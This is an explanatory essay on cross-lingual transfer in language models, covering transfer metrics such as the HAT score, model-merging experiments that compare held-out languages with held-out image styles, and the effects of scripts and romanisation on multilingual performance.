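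Those percentages are slightly inflated, because guessing alone gets half of the two-choice questions right. If the model trained in 25 languages scored 60 on such a test, 96% of that score would be 57.6, which is 7.6 points above chance compared with 10, or only about three quarters of the lead. Even so, most of the ability seems to come from pretraining, which is also the study's conclusion.

Mikaberidze, Saghinadze and colleagues (2025), in *Cross-Prompt Encoder for Low-Performing Languages*, held out languages instead of tasks. They trained a model pretrained on 100 languages to sort texts by topic, and tested it on SIB-200, a dataset that covers about 200 languages. With an existing training method, going from 3 training languages to 92 raised average accuracy on languages outside pretraining from 54.8% to 58.9%. On languages that pretraining had covered, accuracy was 84.7% with only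 3 training languages. Their own method, with 92 training languages, reached 60.8% on languages outside pretraining, which left most of the gap between the two groups.

### What to compare a held-out score with

Before trusting a held-out score, researchers need to check that no closely related task has taught the model the skill in the target language. Ponti and colleagues' two tasks partly overlap, because one of the standard part-of-speech labels marks proper nouns. A model that has learned to tag Wolof has therefore already practised picking out many Wolof names. Translation data is also a concern, because it trains a model to connect languages. Lin and colleagues had translation data in all nine of their held-out parsing languages. Researchers can check the effect of such data by training with and without it, as *Statement-Tuning Enables Efficient Cross-lingual Generalization in Encoder-only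 Models* does for machine translation.

Scoring the pretrained model before fine-tuning shows how much it could already do. *Improving Multilingual Math Reasoning for African Languages* (2025) includes this comparison for languages left out of maths fine-tuning, and finds that training in other African languages improved results in almost all of them. The best model still solved only 28.0% of the problems in Xhosa, so a model can improve clearly on its baseline and remain far from useful. This baseline is informative only if the pretrained model can attempt the task. Sutawika and colleagues give no such score for mT5 because they consider that model unsuitable for testing without fine-tuning.

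Researchers also need a ceiling, the score of a model trained on the held-out pair. *Bootstrapping Embeddings for Low Resource Languages* (2026) compares a model that combines separately trained parts with the base model, a model fine-tuned on English examples and one fine-tuned on Hindi examples, which provides the ceiling for natural language inference in Hindi. If the base model scored 40, the combined model 55 and the Hindi-trained model 65 (invented numbers), the combined model would have gained 15 of the 25 points between the base model and the ceiling, or 60%.

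The ceiling model should have the same training data as the tested model, plus the held-out pair. In Lin and colleagues' results, a small LoRA model trained only on Thai parsing scored 18.3. One whose training included parsing in other languages but not in Thai scored 23.0, and one with parsing in Thai and the other languages scored 37.5. If the Thai-only model were the ceiling, transfer would look better than perfect. *MzansiText and MzansiLM* (2026) compares three choices of training data for South African languages: one task in one language, one task in several languages, and everything together. It notes that earlier work doesn't settle which is best for small models.

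Finally, the test questions should have the same content in every language. The content of one coreference test used by Sutawika and colleagues differs between languages, and they point out that some languages may have harder questions. *One Form to Transfer Them All* (2026) goes further than translation by scoring the same underlying inputs in three written forms of each language, with each prompt written entirely in one form. Translation can also introduce problems. Bajpai and colleagues use a corrected version of a popular multilingual maths test because the original contains translation errors.

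The language of the instructions also affects scores. BLOOMZ averaged 53.0% on inference with English instructions and 40.4% when people translated those instructions into the language of the test sentences. A Thai test with English instructions is partly a test in English, and the 12.6-point difference here is larger than many of the effects researchers hope to measure.

### Four ways to score transfer

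Suppose that a model tries every test question ten times in the source language and ten times in the target language. Let s be the fraction of correct tries on a question in the source language, and t the fraction in the target language. With several target languages, t is the average over them. These pass-rates give four different scores, where Σ means adding up over all the questions:

- Target accuracy is the average of t.
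- The transfer gap is the average of s minus the average of t.
- The transfer score is Σst / Σs.
- The Hardness Adjusted Transfer (HAT) score is Σst / Σs².

The transfer score measures how often the model is right in the target language on questions it gets right in the source language. Bajpai and colleagues introduced the HAT score, which they calculate by plotting each question's source-language pass rate, s, on the horizontal axis and its target-language pass rate, t, on the vertical. The score is the slope of the best-fitting line through the origin. A slope of 1 means the model does equally well in both languages, and a slope of 0.8 means it keeps about 80% of its source pass rate. The line has to pass through the origin because they assume that a model that never answers a question correctly in the source language won't do so in the target language either.

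A small invented example shows why the choice matters. Two models answer three questions, and each keeps exactly 80% of its source-language pass rate on every question. The models differ only in that the second is better in the source language.

| | Weaker model | Stronger model |
|---|---|---|
| Source pass-rates | 1, 0.5, 0 | 1, 1, 0.5 |
| Target pass-rates | 0.8, 0.4, 0 | 0.8, 0.8, 0.4 |
| Target accuracy | 40% | 67% |
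| Transfer gap | 10 points | 17 points |
| Transfer score | 0.67 | 0.72 |
| HAT score | 0.80 | 0.80 |

The stronger model appears to transfer better when measured by target accuracy or the transfer score, but worse when measured by the gap. Only the HAT score is the same for both models. Even with perfect transfer, the transfer score would be below 1 if the model answered the same question correctly on some attempts and incorrectly on others. It would be two thirds if source pass rates were spread evenly from 0 to 1.

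Bajpai and colleagues found the same thing with two real models of different sizes, GPT-OSS 20B and 120B. The test uses questions about facts from Wikipedia pages that exist in only one language, and repeats each question in eleven other languages. Target accuracy was 18.0% for the smaller model and 25.4% for the larger, and the transfer score rose from 53.5 to 61 out of 100, but the HAT score was about 82 for both. The larger model answered more questions correctly in the source language, but was no better at transferring those facts to other languages.

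In another of their comparisons, the transfer gap and the HAT score support opposite conclusions. They tested Google's Gemma-3 models on multiple-choice questions that require academic knowledge and reasoning, with English as the source language. From the 1-billion-parameter model to the 27-billion-parameter one, the gap grew from 2.7 to 6.4 points, which looks like worse transfer, but the HAT score rose from 58.4 to 77.2.

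Both changes are possible because the gap depends on source accuracy as well as on transfer. If t were exactly proportional to s, then

transfer gap = (1 − HAT) × source accuracy

The factor 1 − HAT falls from 0.416 for the small model to 0.228 for the large one, so the gap can grow only if source accuracy rises proportionally by more than enough to offset that fall. With the reported gaps, the formula would put source accuracy at 6.5% for the small model and 28% for the large one. A small model's accuracy is too low to fall far when the language changes, so its gap will be small even if it transfers badly.

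The figure of 6.5% shouldn't be taken literally. Guessing among ten options gets about 10% right, so the proportional line probably fits the small model poorly. Guessing also affects the HAT score. If a model knew nothing in either language and picked at random among ten options on every try, st would average 0.01 and s² would average 0.019, giving a HAT score of about 53. The small Gemma model's 58.4 is not far above that, so part of its apparent transfer may be luck, and the real improvement with size may be larger than the difference in scores.

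The HAT score becomes less stable when a model gets nearly every question right in the source language, because the points on the graph bunch together at one end. On the easiest of the three tests, dropping the requirement that the line pass through the origin changed the ranking of the models considerably (a rank correlation of 0.65, compared with at least 0.96 on the other two). The score also needs ten answers to every question, and its margins of error are roughly 10 to 30%, compared with 5% for the transfer score.

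Bajpai and colleagues therefore still recommend the older measures where source performance stays the same, such as when comparing several target languages in one model. Comparing a held-out score with its ceiling doesn't require a HAT score either, because both come from the same task in the same language.

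## Is an unseen language harder than an unseen style of image?

The suggestion that unseen languages are harder than unseen styles of image rests on the contrast between the image and language results in *Realistic Evaluation of Model Merging for Compositional Generalization*. But the two sets of experiments also differed in many other ways, some of which could produce the same contrast.

### Two grids of different shapes

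The language grid has 25 cells, and Tam and colleagues had data for 20 of them:

| Task | English | Arabic | Thai | German | Korean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Question answering | **training** | held-out | held-out | held-out | – |
| Natural language inference | held-out | **training** | held-out | held-out | – |
| Summarisation | held-out | held-out | **training** | held-out | held-out |
| Same word sense? | held-out | – | – | **training** | held-out |
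| Is the question answerable? | held-out | held-out | held-out | – | **training** |

That makes five training pairs and 15 held-out pairs. Four of the held-out pairs are in English, so the experiment also tests transfer into English. In 13 of the 15, the model learned the task in a language that uses a different script from the test language. The two exceptions are questions in German and word senses in English. The paper reports only averages over all the held-out pairs, so we can't tell whether the model did better on these two than on the rest.

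For images, Tam and colleagues used DomainNet, a collection of 586,000 pictures of 345 kinds of object, such as apples and shovels. The objects fall into 24 categories, such as fruit and tools, and the pictures come in six styles: photographs, paintings, sketches, clip art, infographics and quick line drawings. Each category appears in training in only one style, so 24 of the 144 pairs of category and style are used for training and 120 are held out. There are four times as many categories as styles, so each style has four training pairs, whereas each language has only one. For quick drawings, the four are fruit, music, sport and trees.

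The image model was CLIP, which OpenAI trained on pictures and their captions. CLIP turns each picture or caption into a list of numbers, and training brings a picture's list closer to its caption's. To classify a picture, CLIP picks the object name, out of 345, whose list is closest to the picture's. Tam and colleagues fine-tuned the part that processes pictures and left the lists for the names unchanged. They also ran a third set of experiments on the same pairs with Stable Diffusion 2.1, a model that generates pictures from captions.

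### Turning several models into one

For M fine-tuned copies of a model, simple averaging gives:

θ_merged = (θ₁ + θ₂ + … + θ_M) / M

Another method, task arithmetic, works with the changes that fine-tuning made. Subtracting the pretrained parameters θ₀ from those of copy i gives its task vector, τᵢ = θᵢ − θ₀. The merged model is the pretrained one plus a scaled sum of all the task vectors:

θ_merged = θ₀ + λ(τ₁ + τ₂ + … + τ_M)

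Suppose one parameter starts at 2.0. Training on questions raises it to 2.6, and training on summaries lowers it to 1.8, so the task vectors are +0.6 and −0.2. With λ = 0.5, the merged value is 2.0 + 0.5 × 0.4 = 2.2, the same as the plain average. With λ = 1, it is 2.4. With M task vectors, λ = 1/M gives the average, and a larger λ moves the model further from where it started.

The other six methods refine these two. SLERP moves between models along a curve, so that the parameters don't shrink overall as they can in a plain average. DARE drops a random part of each task vector and scales up the rest. TIES discards small changes, decides for each parameter whether the overall change is up or down, and averages only the changes in that direction. For each parameter, Fisher merging gives more weight to the copy whose predictions depend most on it. RegMean and MaTS use statistics from the training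 tasks to look for parameters that suit all the copies, which takes much more computation.

The value of λ matters a great deal. With five language models, averaging is the same as λ = 0.2, and the scores for the two match to within a tenth of a point. With 24 image models, averaging corresponds to a λ of about 0.04, which is below 0.1, the lowest value that Tam and colleagues tried for task arithmetic. Accuracy on held-out images was 59.6% at 0.1, 52.0% at 0.2, 2.5% at 0.5 and 0.2% at 1.0, which is no better than picking one of 345 names at random.

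### What merging did to the scores

The September 2024 version of the paper gives these scores. "Multitask" is a single model trained on all the training pairs together, without merging.

| Method | Images, training pairs | Images, held-out pairs | Language, training pairs | Language, held-out pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pretrained model | 60.8 | 59.4 | 25.5 | 19.8 |
| Multitask | 78.6 | 55.0 | 68.1 | 18.8 |
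| Averaging | 63.2 | 60.7 | 41.4 | 16.3 |
| SLERP | 63.1 | 60.7 | 41.3 | 16.4 |
| Task arithmetic | 62.8 | 59.6 | 44.7 | 18.1 |
| DARE | 62.9 | 59.6 | 44.8 | 18.1 |
| TIES | 63.2 | 60.7 | 47.6 | 17.5 |
| Fisher merging | 63.5 | 60.5 | 26.7 | 24.8 |
| RegMean | 66.2 | 61.5 | 50.5 | 15.6 |
| MaTS | 66.4 | 61.5 | 52.6 | 15.8 |

All eight merged image models beat the pretrained model on held-out pairs, but by at most 2.1 points. Among the language models, MaTS doubled the score on training pairs but lost four points on held-out ones. Only Fisher merging improved the held-out score, and it barely improved the score on training pairs.

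Merging also helped the image generator. Its held-out score, which measures how well a picture matches its caption, rose from 31.6 to about 32.8 with simple averaging, compared with 32.2 for the multitask model. This partly answers the earlier objection that the comparison is between recognising images and writing text, because the generator has to produce a picture in the requested style.

The TIES result for language is uncertain because two tables give different scores. In the table that compares the resources each method needs, TIES scores 17.5 on the held-out pairs, below the pretrained model's 19.8. In the other, which covers ten settings of TIES, it scores between 20.0 and 26.1, above the pretrained model at every setting. The best setting also scored 47.0 on the training pairs. If the second table is right, a merged language model learned the training tasks and still improved on the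 held-out pairs by more than six points. Either way, most of the methods score below the pretrained model, as Tam and colleagues report.

### Scores that guessing could match

The language scores average quite different measures: accuracy for three of the tasks, the average of exact matches and F1 for question answering, and overlap with a reference summary for summarisation. A score of 20 therefore has no simple meaning, and it helps to work out what a model with no skill could score.

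Eight of the 15 held-out pairs ask the model to choose from a fixed set of answers. Random guessing gets a third of the answers right on the three inference pairs and half on the five pairs about word senses and answerability. If a model guessed on these eight pairs and scored zero on everything else, its average would be

(3 × 33.3 + 5 × 50) / 15 = 23.3

This assumes that every pair counts equally and that the correct answers are evenly spread. The pretrained model scored 19.8, the multitask model 18.8 and MaTS 15.8, all below the guessing level. So the models must often have been biased towards a wrong answer or failed to give a valid one, for example by answering in the wrong language. Fisher merging, the best method in the table above, beat the guessing level by only 1.5 points.

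The same calculation for the five training pairs gives 26.7, which is also the score for Fisher merging. That model may have learned little more than to pick one of the permitted answers. It could also have done better than chance on questions and worse than chance elsewhere, which could give the same average.

These scores support the claim that the language test was difficult, in that every model did badly, but they are a weak basis for comparing languages with image styles. When a score drops from 19.8 to 15.8, both below the guessing level, the change may reflect the form of the answers more than what the model understood. On images, guessing scores 0.3%, so a rise from 59.4% to 61.5% means that the model recognised more objects.

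The held-out pairs also seem to be inherently harder. The pretrained mT5 scored 5.7 points lower on them than on the training pairs, although it had not been fine-tuned on either set. Part of the reason is that summaries make up four of the 15 held-out pairs but only one of the five training pairs. For the pretrained CLIP, the two sets differed by 1.4 points.

### Why learning the tasks went with worse transfer

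Tam and colleagues also point out that merging methods that did better on training pairs tended to do better on held-out pairs for images, but worse for language. The correlations calculated from the table are 0.83 for images and −0.88 for language, where 1 or −1 would mean that the points lie exactly on a line.

However, the negative correlation depends largely on Fisher merging, which has by far the lowest training score and the highest held-out score. Across the other seven methods, the correlation is −0.36. Replacing the TIES score with one of the higher figures for the same training score then brings the correlation close to zero. With so few methods, there may be no general trade-off.

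If an unseen language is harder, the form of the answers is a plausible explanation. Every image copy does the same job, matching a picture to one of the same 345 names, so learning to recognise fruit in quick drawings can't teach CLIP to give the wrong kind of answer for a bird. The language copies learn five different jobs between them, such as copying a phrase from a passage, writing a summary or picking a label. The copy that learned Thai from summaries was trained only to summarise Thai text. A merging method that preserves more of this training may also make the merged model more likely to summarise Thai text when the task requires a different kind of answer.

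The task arithmetic results fit this explanation. On the held-out pairs, the merged model scored 18.3 at λ = 0.1 (half the strength of averaging), 16.2 at 0.2 and 14.1 at 1.0, so the score tended to fall as the model moved further from the pretrained one. The best setting on the training pairs was also 0.1. Moving further didn't improve performance even on those tasks, which suggests that the copies were interfering with one another.

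### Other differences between the experiments

The number of merged models also differed, with 24 for images and five for language. Tam and colleagues repeated the image experiment with fewer models, averaging over ten random selections for each number. With two models, every method did worse than the pretrained CLIP on held-out pairs. With five, the best methods reached 59.4%, the same as the pretrained model. Merging helped only with six or more. So with as few models as in the language experiment, merging didn't improve image classification either.

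The match is imperfect because the paper describes the held-out image data as fixed. When five models cover only five of the 24 categories, most of the held-out pairs must involve a category that none of the models was trained on, a problem the language test didn't have. Even so, it would be hard to attribute the original contrast to languages without running both experiments with similar numbers of models and similar coverage of the held-out pairs.

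The multitask models, which involve no merging, show the opposite pattern. Training on all the pairs together lowered CLIP's score on held-out images by 4.4 points and mT5's score on held-out language pairs by 1.0 point. The language scores had less room to fall because they were already so low, but the image result shows that a drop below the pretrained model can happen with images too.

Fine-tuning also went on for much longer in the language experiments. Each copy of mT5 could train for up to 5,000 steps of 1,024 examples (about five million in total), while each copy of CLIP could train for at most 1,000 steps of 128. Both could stop early if they were no longer improving. A longer run doesn't necessarily move a model further, but it gives the copies more opportunity to diverge, which could make them harder to merge.

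The pretrained models also started from very different levels. CLIP could already classify about 60% of the images, whereas mT5 scored around the level of guessing. *Will it Merge?* (Rahamim, Yehudai and colleagues, 2026) found that the pretrained model's existing knowledge was a dominant factor in how well fine-tuned models merge. Models merged better when the pretrained model already knew their fine-tuning examples well. By that measure, the CLIP copies should merge more successfully than the mT5 copies even if new languages and new styles were equally hard.

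To separate these explanations, researchers could give both kinds of model a single task with a fixed list of answers. The rows of the language grid might be groups of topics, such as sports and diseases. The model would learn to sort texts about sports in English and texts about diseases in Thai, then be tested on texts about sports in Thai. Sorting texts resembles recognising fruit in a new style much more than answering questions does. Alternatively, the image grid could have separate tasks, such as counting objects, naming them and describing a scene.

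Each setting used a single pretrained model, so it is also unclear how far the results extend to other models. *What Matters for Model Merging at Scale?* notes that earlier studies mostly merged a few small models, which left open how model size and the quality of the pretrained model affect the result. *MergeBench* (2025) covers eight newer models with two to nine billion parameters. But it treats multilingual understanding as a separate skill, like mathematics, coding, safety and following instructions, so its results bear more on whether a merged model keeps several skills than on whether it can use one of them in a new language.

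### Styles that the model had already seen

CLIP's good scores on held-out images might come more from its pretraining than from combining a category and a style. The web is full of drawings and clip art, so CLIP may have learned to recognise a drawn bird before fine-tuning.

Mayilvahanan, Zimmermann and colleagues (2024), in *In Search of Forgotten Domain Generalization*, measured how much this matters. They removed near-duplicates from LAION, a public collection of captioned web images, leaving about 200 million. They labelled 19,000 of these by hand as natural images (mostly photographs), renditions (such as drawings, paintings and clip art) or ambiguous. They then trained classifiers on these labels and used them to find that at least 7.9% of the deduplicated set, or about 16 million images, were renditions.

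They then trained new CLIP models on 57 million images each. One was trained only on natural images, another on the same collection with 13 million of them replaced by renditions, and a third on a random sample of the web images. To make the tests fair, they removed pictures in the wrong style from the test sets.

| Training images | Accuracy on natural images | Accuracy on renditions |
|---|---|---|
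| Natural images only | 39.7 | 17.8 |
| With 13 million renditions | 39.0 | 40.8 |
| Random web sample | 37.0 | 39.6 |

CLIP trained without renditions was less than half as accurate on them as CLIP trained on ordinary web data, although it was slightly more accurate on natural images. The drop in accuracy was similar for training sets from 4 million to 57 million images, which makes it less likely that more photographs would fix it. The model still recognised renditions far more often than chance, so some of its knowledge carried over.

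BLOOMZ, the large multilingual model described earlier, had a smaller lead over guessing in languages that its developers had not intended to include in pretraining. Depending on the task, that lead was between about a fifth and two thirds of its lead in the other languages. CLIP kept 45% of its accuracy on renditions, which falls inside that range. The comparison is loose, partly because BLOOM's pretraining contained traces of the unintended languages, and leaving them out completely might have lowered its scores further. But the loss from leaving a style out of pretraining is large enough that unseen styles no longer look easier than unseen languages.

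Mayilvahanan and colleagues also found misplaced pictures in several of DomainNet's test sets, including clip art and paintings. At least 5% of the pictures in each of these sets were natural images among renditions, or renditions among natural images. A test on a held-out style may therefore include a few photographs.

Having similar pictures in the pretraining data is not enough for good performance. *Is Large-Scale Pretraining the Secret to Good Domain Generalization?* (Teterwak, Saito and colleagues, 2024) compared two predictors of which pictures a fine-tuned CLIP model would get right in a style left out of fine-tuning. How closely a picture resembled anything in the pretraining data was a fairly weak predictor. How closely the pretrained model already matched the picture with its correct name was a much better one.

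They used the second measure to split each test set in two. On DomainNet, the pretrained model scored 74.9% on the pictures it already matched well and 26.3% on the rest. Part of this gap is expected, because CLIP chooses its answers by the same kind of match. More tellingly, fine-tuning did little to close the gap. Plain fine-tuning on five styles lowered both scores on the sixth, to 63.1% and 22.3%. The best single method reached 33.9% on the badly matched pictures, compared with 48.8% for a model that had trained on the left-out style.

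These experiments also help to explain the merging results. On all of DomainNet, the pretrained model in Teterwak and colleagues' study scored 59.5%, and plain fine-tuning on the other styles reduced this to 50.5%. Averaging the parameters from many points in a single training run gave 58.9%, still slightly below the pretrained model. Averaging may help mainly because it preserves what the model learned in pretraining. In the merging experiments, that could account for 4.4 of the 5.7 points by which averaging beat multitask training on held-out images. The other 1.3 points, the gain over the pretrained model, are possible evidence that the merged model combined a category from one copy with a style from another.

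### New objects in a familiar style

To test composition in images properly, researchers need to control the pretraining data. In *When and How Does CLIP Enable Domain and Compositional Generalization?*, Kempf, Schrodi and colleagues (2025) trained small CLIP models from scratch, mostly on photographs, with chosen parts of DomainNet added. The test always used the same 15 objects, including bananas, penguins and saxophones, in a style they had never appeared in during training. The model had to choose from all 345 DomainNet class names.

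They varied what else the model had seen, which could be other objects in the test style, the 15 objects in other styles, or both. This is a test of composition, by the definition used here, if the model had seen other objects in the test style. The last row is a ceiling, from a model that also trained on the 15 objects in the test style.

| Training images besides photographs | Clip art | Infographic | Painting | Quick drawing | Sketch |
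|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 20.3 | 11.8 | 34.1 | 0.8 | 19.5 |
| All objects in other styles | 27.4 | 13.6 | 33.8 | 4.8 | 30.1 |
| Other objects in the test style | 17.1 | 10.8 | 31.4 | 2.0 | 19.2 |
| Both of these | 27.6 | 12.7 | 34.6 | 1.7 | 28.1 |
| Both, plus the 15 objects in the test style | 36.6 | 18.8 | 41.8 | 51.5 | 44.3 |

Training on the same objects in a variety of other styles helped models recognise them in clip art and sketches. Surprisingly, training on other objects in the test style didn't help. A model trained on DomainNet's sketches of hundreds of other kinds of object was slightly worse at recognising sketched penguins than one trained on none of those sketches.

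Kempf and colleagues suspected that a model that sees sketches of only some of the possible answers can learn that a sketch always shows one of those. They tested this by replacing the training sketches with sketches of objects that were not among the 345 answers. Accuracy on the held-out sketches rose from 28.1% to 36.9%. That closes about 70% of the gap between the model with only photographs and the ceiling, so CLIP can combine a known object with a known style reasonably well when its training doesn't teach it that the two don't occur together.

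The same shortcut was available in the merging experiments. A multitask CLIP model could learn that quick drawings only show things from four categories, which would explain its poor results on held-out images. The shortcut is easier to learn for language, because each language appears with a single task. A multitask mT5 could learn that the task for Korean text is always to judge whether a question is answerable. It would then fail at Korean summaries even if Korean were no harder for it than a new style of image is for CLIP.

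The table also suggests that some visual styles are far apart. A model trained almost entirely on photographs scored 34.1% on paintings, against a ceiling of 41.8%, but only 0.8% on quick drawings, against a ceiling of 51.5%. When Kempf and colleagues added the other styles one at a time, clip art and paintings helped most with sketches, while infographics and quick drawings helped little or did slight harm. Related languages had a similar effect in the tagging experiments described earlier. New styles and new languages both vary widely in difficulty, so which is harder depends on the style and language that researchers compare.

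### What would a foreign script look like in a picture?

Quick drawings are the nearest thing in DomainNet to an unfamiliar script. They are rough doodles without colour, shading or texture, so they lack most of the cues that identify a banana in a photograph. Kempf and colleagues' model recognised 50.7% of quick drawings of objects it had seen drawn this way in training, but only 1.7% of those showing the 15 held-out objects, which it had seen in every style except this one. Someone who has memorised a few hundred Thai words by sight but can't read a new one has a similar problem.

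Kempf and colleagues first suspected the captions, half of which named the style and might have encouraged the model to treat quick drawings as a separate subject. When every caption was neutral, the model's final representations of quick drawings moved closer to those of other pictures, but accuracy on the held-out objects fell to 0.7%. Earlier stages of processing still differed. For the same object, the model used fewer of the neurons that mattered for other styles when it processed a quick drawing, and the pathways were less similar, with an index of 0.218 compared with 0.268 for the other styles. The researchers conclude that a model must share some intermediate processing between styles to transfer what it knows.

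The analogy with script is limited, because a doodle of a banana still looks a little like a banana, while the Thai word for "banana" looks nothing like the fruit or the English word. A closer visual equivalent would be to cut every picture into small squares and rearrange them by one fixed rule, which would keep all the information but remove the familiar outlines. The same rule would apply to every object, much as the letters of a script recur from word to word, so a model that had learned it from some objects could in principle use it for others.

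The fairer comparison proposed earlier could use rearranged pictures as the image model's second style and set that model against one trained on two languages. Neither model should have help that the other lacks, so the image model should not be trained the way CLIP was. People caption a photograph and a sketch of a dog with the same word, so CLIP's pretraining repeatedly links the two styles through a shared label. mT5's pretraining provides no such label for "dog" in English and Thai, except where translations happen to appear on the same web page.

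## Writing systems: what a shared or different script changes

Most held-out pairs in the merging grid involve a change of script. The languages usually differ in vocabulary and grammar too, so a low score could have several causes. The clearest evidence about script comes from languages written in more than one script.

### One word in two scripts

Serbian speakers use the Latin and Cyrillic alphabets interchangeably, so the word for "book" can be "knjiga" or "књига". A computer stores each character as a number, and the two alphabets have separate numbers even for letters that look identical. The final "a" is number 97 in Latin and 1,072 in Cyrillic. The usual storage format turns each number into one or more bytes, which are values from 0 to 255. An unaccented Latin letter takes one byte, below 128, and a Cyrillic letter takes two, both 128 or above, so the two spellings have no bytes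 in common.

Hindi and Urdu have the same word for "book", pronounced "kitaab", and their speakers can largely understand each other. But the languages are written in different scripts, so the two spellings have no characters in common.

| Language and script | "Book" | Characters | Bytes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Serbian, Latin | knjiga | 6 | 6 |
| Serbian, Cyrillic | књига | 5 | 10 |
| Hindi, Devanagari | किताब | 5 | 15 |
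| Urdu, Arabic script | کتاب | 4 | 8 |

Many tokenizers start from bytes and build longer tokens by repeatedly joining the pair of neighbouring units that occurs most often in a large sample of text. Each joined pair is added to the vocabulary until it is full. Two spellings with no bytes in common therefore can't share a token. Common Latin spellings soon get tokens of their own, while a script that is rare in the sample may stay in small pieces. Gurgurov, Saji and colleagues (2026) note in *The Latin Substrate* that Meta's Llama-2 has single tokens for Devanagari characters, but the newer Llama-3 splits them into bytes.

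Finally, the model uses each token's entry number to look up its embedding, a list of numbers that the rest of the network works with. The embeddings start out random, so before training "knjiga" is no closer to "књига" than to any other word. Pires, Schlinger and Garrette (2019), in *How multilingual is Multilingual BERT?*, suggest that numerals and web addresses help the model connect languages, because they look the same in all of them and give it some fixed points to start from.

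### What else changes with the script

Pires and colleagues trained multilingual BERT to tag parts of speech in English, then tested it in other languages. It tagged 87.1% of words correctly in Bulgarian and only 49.4% in Japanese, although neither language uses the Latin alphabet. Bulgarian is distantly related to English and has similar word order, whereas Japanese is unrelated and puts the verb last. A researcher who compared English with Japanese alone could easily have blamed the script for a drop in accuracy that has other causes.

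The amount of training data also varies with script. Muller, Anastasopoulos and colleagues (2020) report in *When Being Unseen from mBERT is just the Beginning* that more than 77% of multilingual BERT's vocabulary is in Latin script and only 1% is in Georgian script. Tokenizers also split text more finely in some scripts than in others. In *One Form to Transfer Them All*, a tokenizer built for eight languages produced about three times as many tokens for Hindi, Tamil and Malayalam in their own scripts as for the same text in Latin letters. The model then has to assemble each word from more pieces.

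Serbian avoids most of these problems. Each letter of one alphabet corresponds to a letter or pair of letters in the other, so a program can convert a text without changing a word. In *One Language, Two Scripts*, Karne (2026) also found that the two versions of a sentence differ by only one or two tokens on average in Google's Gemma models. For most other languages, researchers have to make the second version themselves by transliteration, or rewriting a text in another script. Transliteration into Latin letters is called romanisation.

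Romanisation can change more than the script. *Scripts Through Time* (2026) points out that many Chinese words that look different sound alike, so spelling them by sound removes distinctions in meaning. Everyday romanised Urdu has no standard spelling, and *Evaluating Large Language Models on Urdu Idioms* (2025) gives this as one reason models translate it less well than Urdu in its own script.

### Early tests with Hindi, Urdu and Uyghur

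Pires and colleagues trained multilingual BERT to tag parts of speech in Urdu, then tested it on Hindi, where its accuracy was 91.1%, compared with 97.1% after training in Hindi. When trained in Hindi and tested on Urdu, it scored 85.9%, compared with 93.8% after training in Urdu. Accuracy was only six to eight points lower without any tagged training words in the target script.

Multilingual BERT was trained on ordinary Hindi and English, then tested on sentences that mix the two languages. It scored 86.6% when the Hindi words were in Devanagari, but only 50.4% when the same words were in Latin letters. The model lacked experience of Hindi in Latin letters, not of the alphabet itself, since it had seen far more Latin script than Devanagari. After training on tagged examples of the romanised mixture, it reached 85.6%.

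Muller and colleagues tested multilingual BERT on languages it had not seen in pretraining. One was Uyghur, which is related to Turkish but written in a form of Arabic script. They rewrote it in Latin letters following Turkish spelling conventions, so that related words would look alike, and then trained the model to find names in it. The table gives the F1 scores for Uyghur and three other unseen languages, after further training on plain text in each.

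| Language | Original script | Score in original script | Score in Latin script |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uyghur | Arabic | 34.7 | 55.2 |
| Sorani Kurdish | Arabic | 75.6 | 82.7 |
| Meadow Mari | Cyrillic | 57.6 | 65.9 |
| Mingrelian | Georgian | 68.4 | 62.6 |

Mingrelian got worse because its closest relative in pretraining is Georgian, and romanisation hid the resemblance. Romanisation also lowered scores by two to seven points for Arabic, Russian and Japanese, which were included in pretraining, so Latin letters are not easier in themselves. A model that Muller and colleagues trained from scratch on Uyghur alone scored about the same in either script (41.4 and 41.7). Romanising Uyghur helped multilingual BERT because it let the model use what it had learned from Turkish. These experiments don't test held-out pairs, though, because the models also trained on the task in the target language.

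*MuRIL* (2021) kept the script the same and changed the pretraining. Its model for Indian languages was pretrained on data that included transliterated text. The model averaged 57.7 at finding names in seven romanised languages, compared with 14.2 for multilingual BERT, but scored only 7.0 for romanised Tamil.

Transfer between two scripts of the same language can therefore be worse than transfer between two languages. *Analyzing the Effect of Linguistic Similarity on Cross-Lingual Transfer* (2025) tested topic classification in eight languages that are each written in two scripts. Multilingual BERT's accuracy was between 42.2% and 79.9% when the training and test texts used the same script, but between 8.3% and 45.6% when they used different ones. Some of the different-script scores are below the 14% expected from guessing among seven topics. The pretraining data probably contained very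 little text for some of these combinations of language and script, whereas it included a Wikipedia for both Hindi and Urdu.

### Romanising before pretraining and after it

If exposure matters this much, it should make a difference when romanisation takes place. In *One Form to Transfer Them All*, Zhang and colleagues pretrained models from scratch on English, Spanish, Russian, Polish, Hindi, Urdu, Tamil and Malayalam. Some models saw every language in its own script and others saw everything in Latin letters. The researchers then tested them on sorting requests to a digital assistant by purpose, in four languages that they had left out of pretraining. These are the F1 scores of the largest models, without any training in those four languages:

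| Pretraining text | French | Arabic | Greek | Bengali |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original scripts | 36.1 | 15.7 | 11.6 | 3.6 |
| Latin letters | 44.4 | 13.3 | 19.3 | 31.2 |

Bengali gained the most. It is related to Hindi but written in a script that none of the eight pretraining languages uses. French gained eight points even though its script hardly changed, so something besides script must have helped. The tokenizer may have contributed, since it no longer had to divide its vocabulary among several scripts. Arabic did slightly worse, perhaps because it had benefited from the similarity between its original script and Urdu's.

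Romanising only at the fine-tuning stage lowered scores on languages the model had been pretrained on. On natural language inference, the large model that used original scripts throughout averaged 79.7 over the eight pretraining languages, and the one that used Latin letters throughout averaged 81.6. A model pretrained on original scripts, then fine-tuned and tested on romanised text, averaged only 70.4. The same late switch helped GPT-2, an older model pretrained only on English, because romanising did not discard anything it had learned about other scripts.

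### Romanised messages and newer models

Much larger models still lose accuracy on romanised text. *Script Gap* (Khullar, Desai and colleagues, 2025) tested models on messages that people had sent to an Indian maternal health service. The models had to decide whether each message described an emergency, did not, or gave too little information to tell. Most of the Hindi and Telugu messages were in Latin letters, which is how many people would write to such a system.

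People who write in different scripts may also have different medical concerns. To rule this out, Khullar and colleagues took 453 health questions from an existing benchmark and had GPT-4o translate each one into six languages, in both native and Latin script. The score across five models was 5.4 points lower on average for the romanised versions. With the real messages, they also tried converting romanised text to native script before asking for a decision:

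| Messages | GPT-4o | Qwen3-80B |
|---|---|---|
| In native script | 78.5 | 78.2 |
| Romanised | 75.9 | 70.5 |
| Romanised, then converted to native script | 80.1 | 78.0 |

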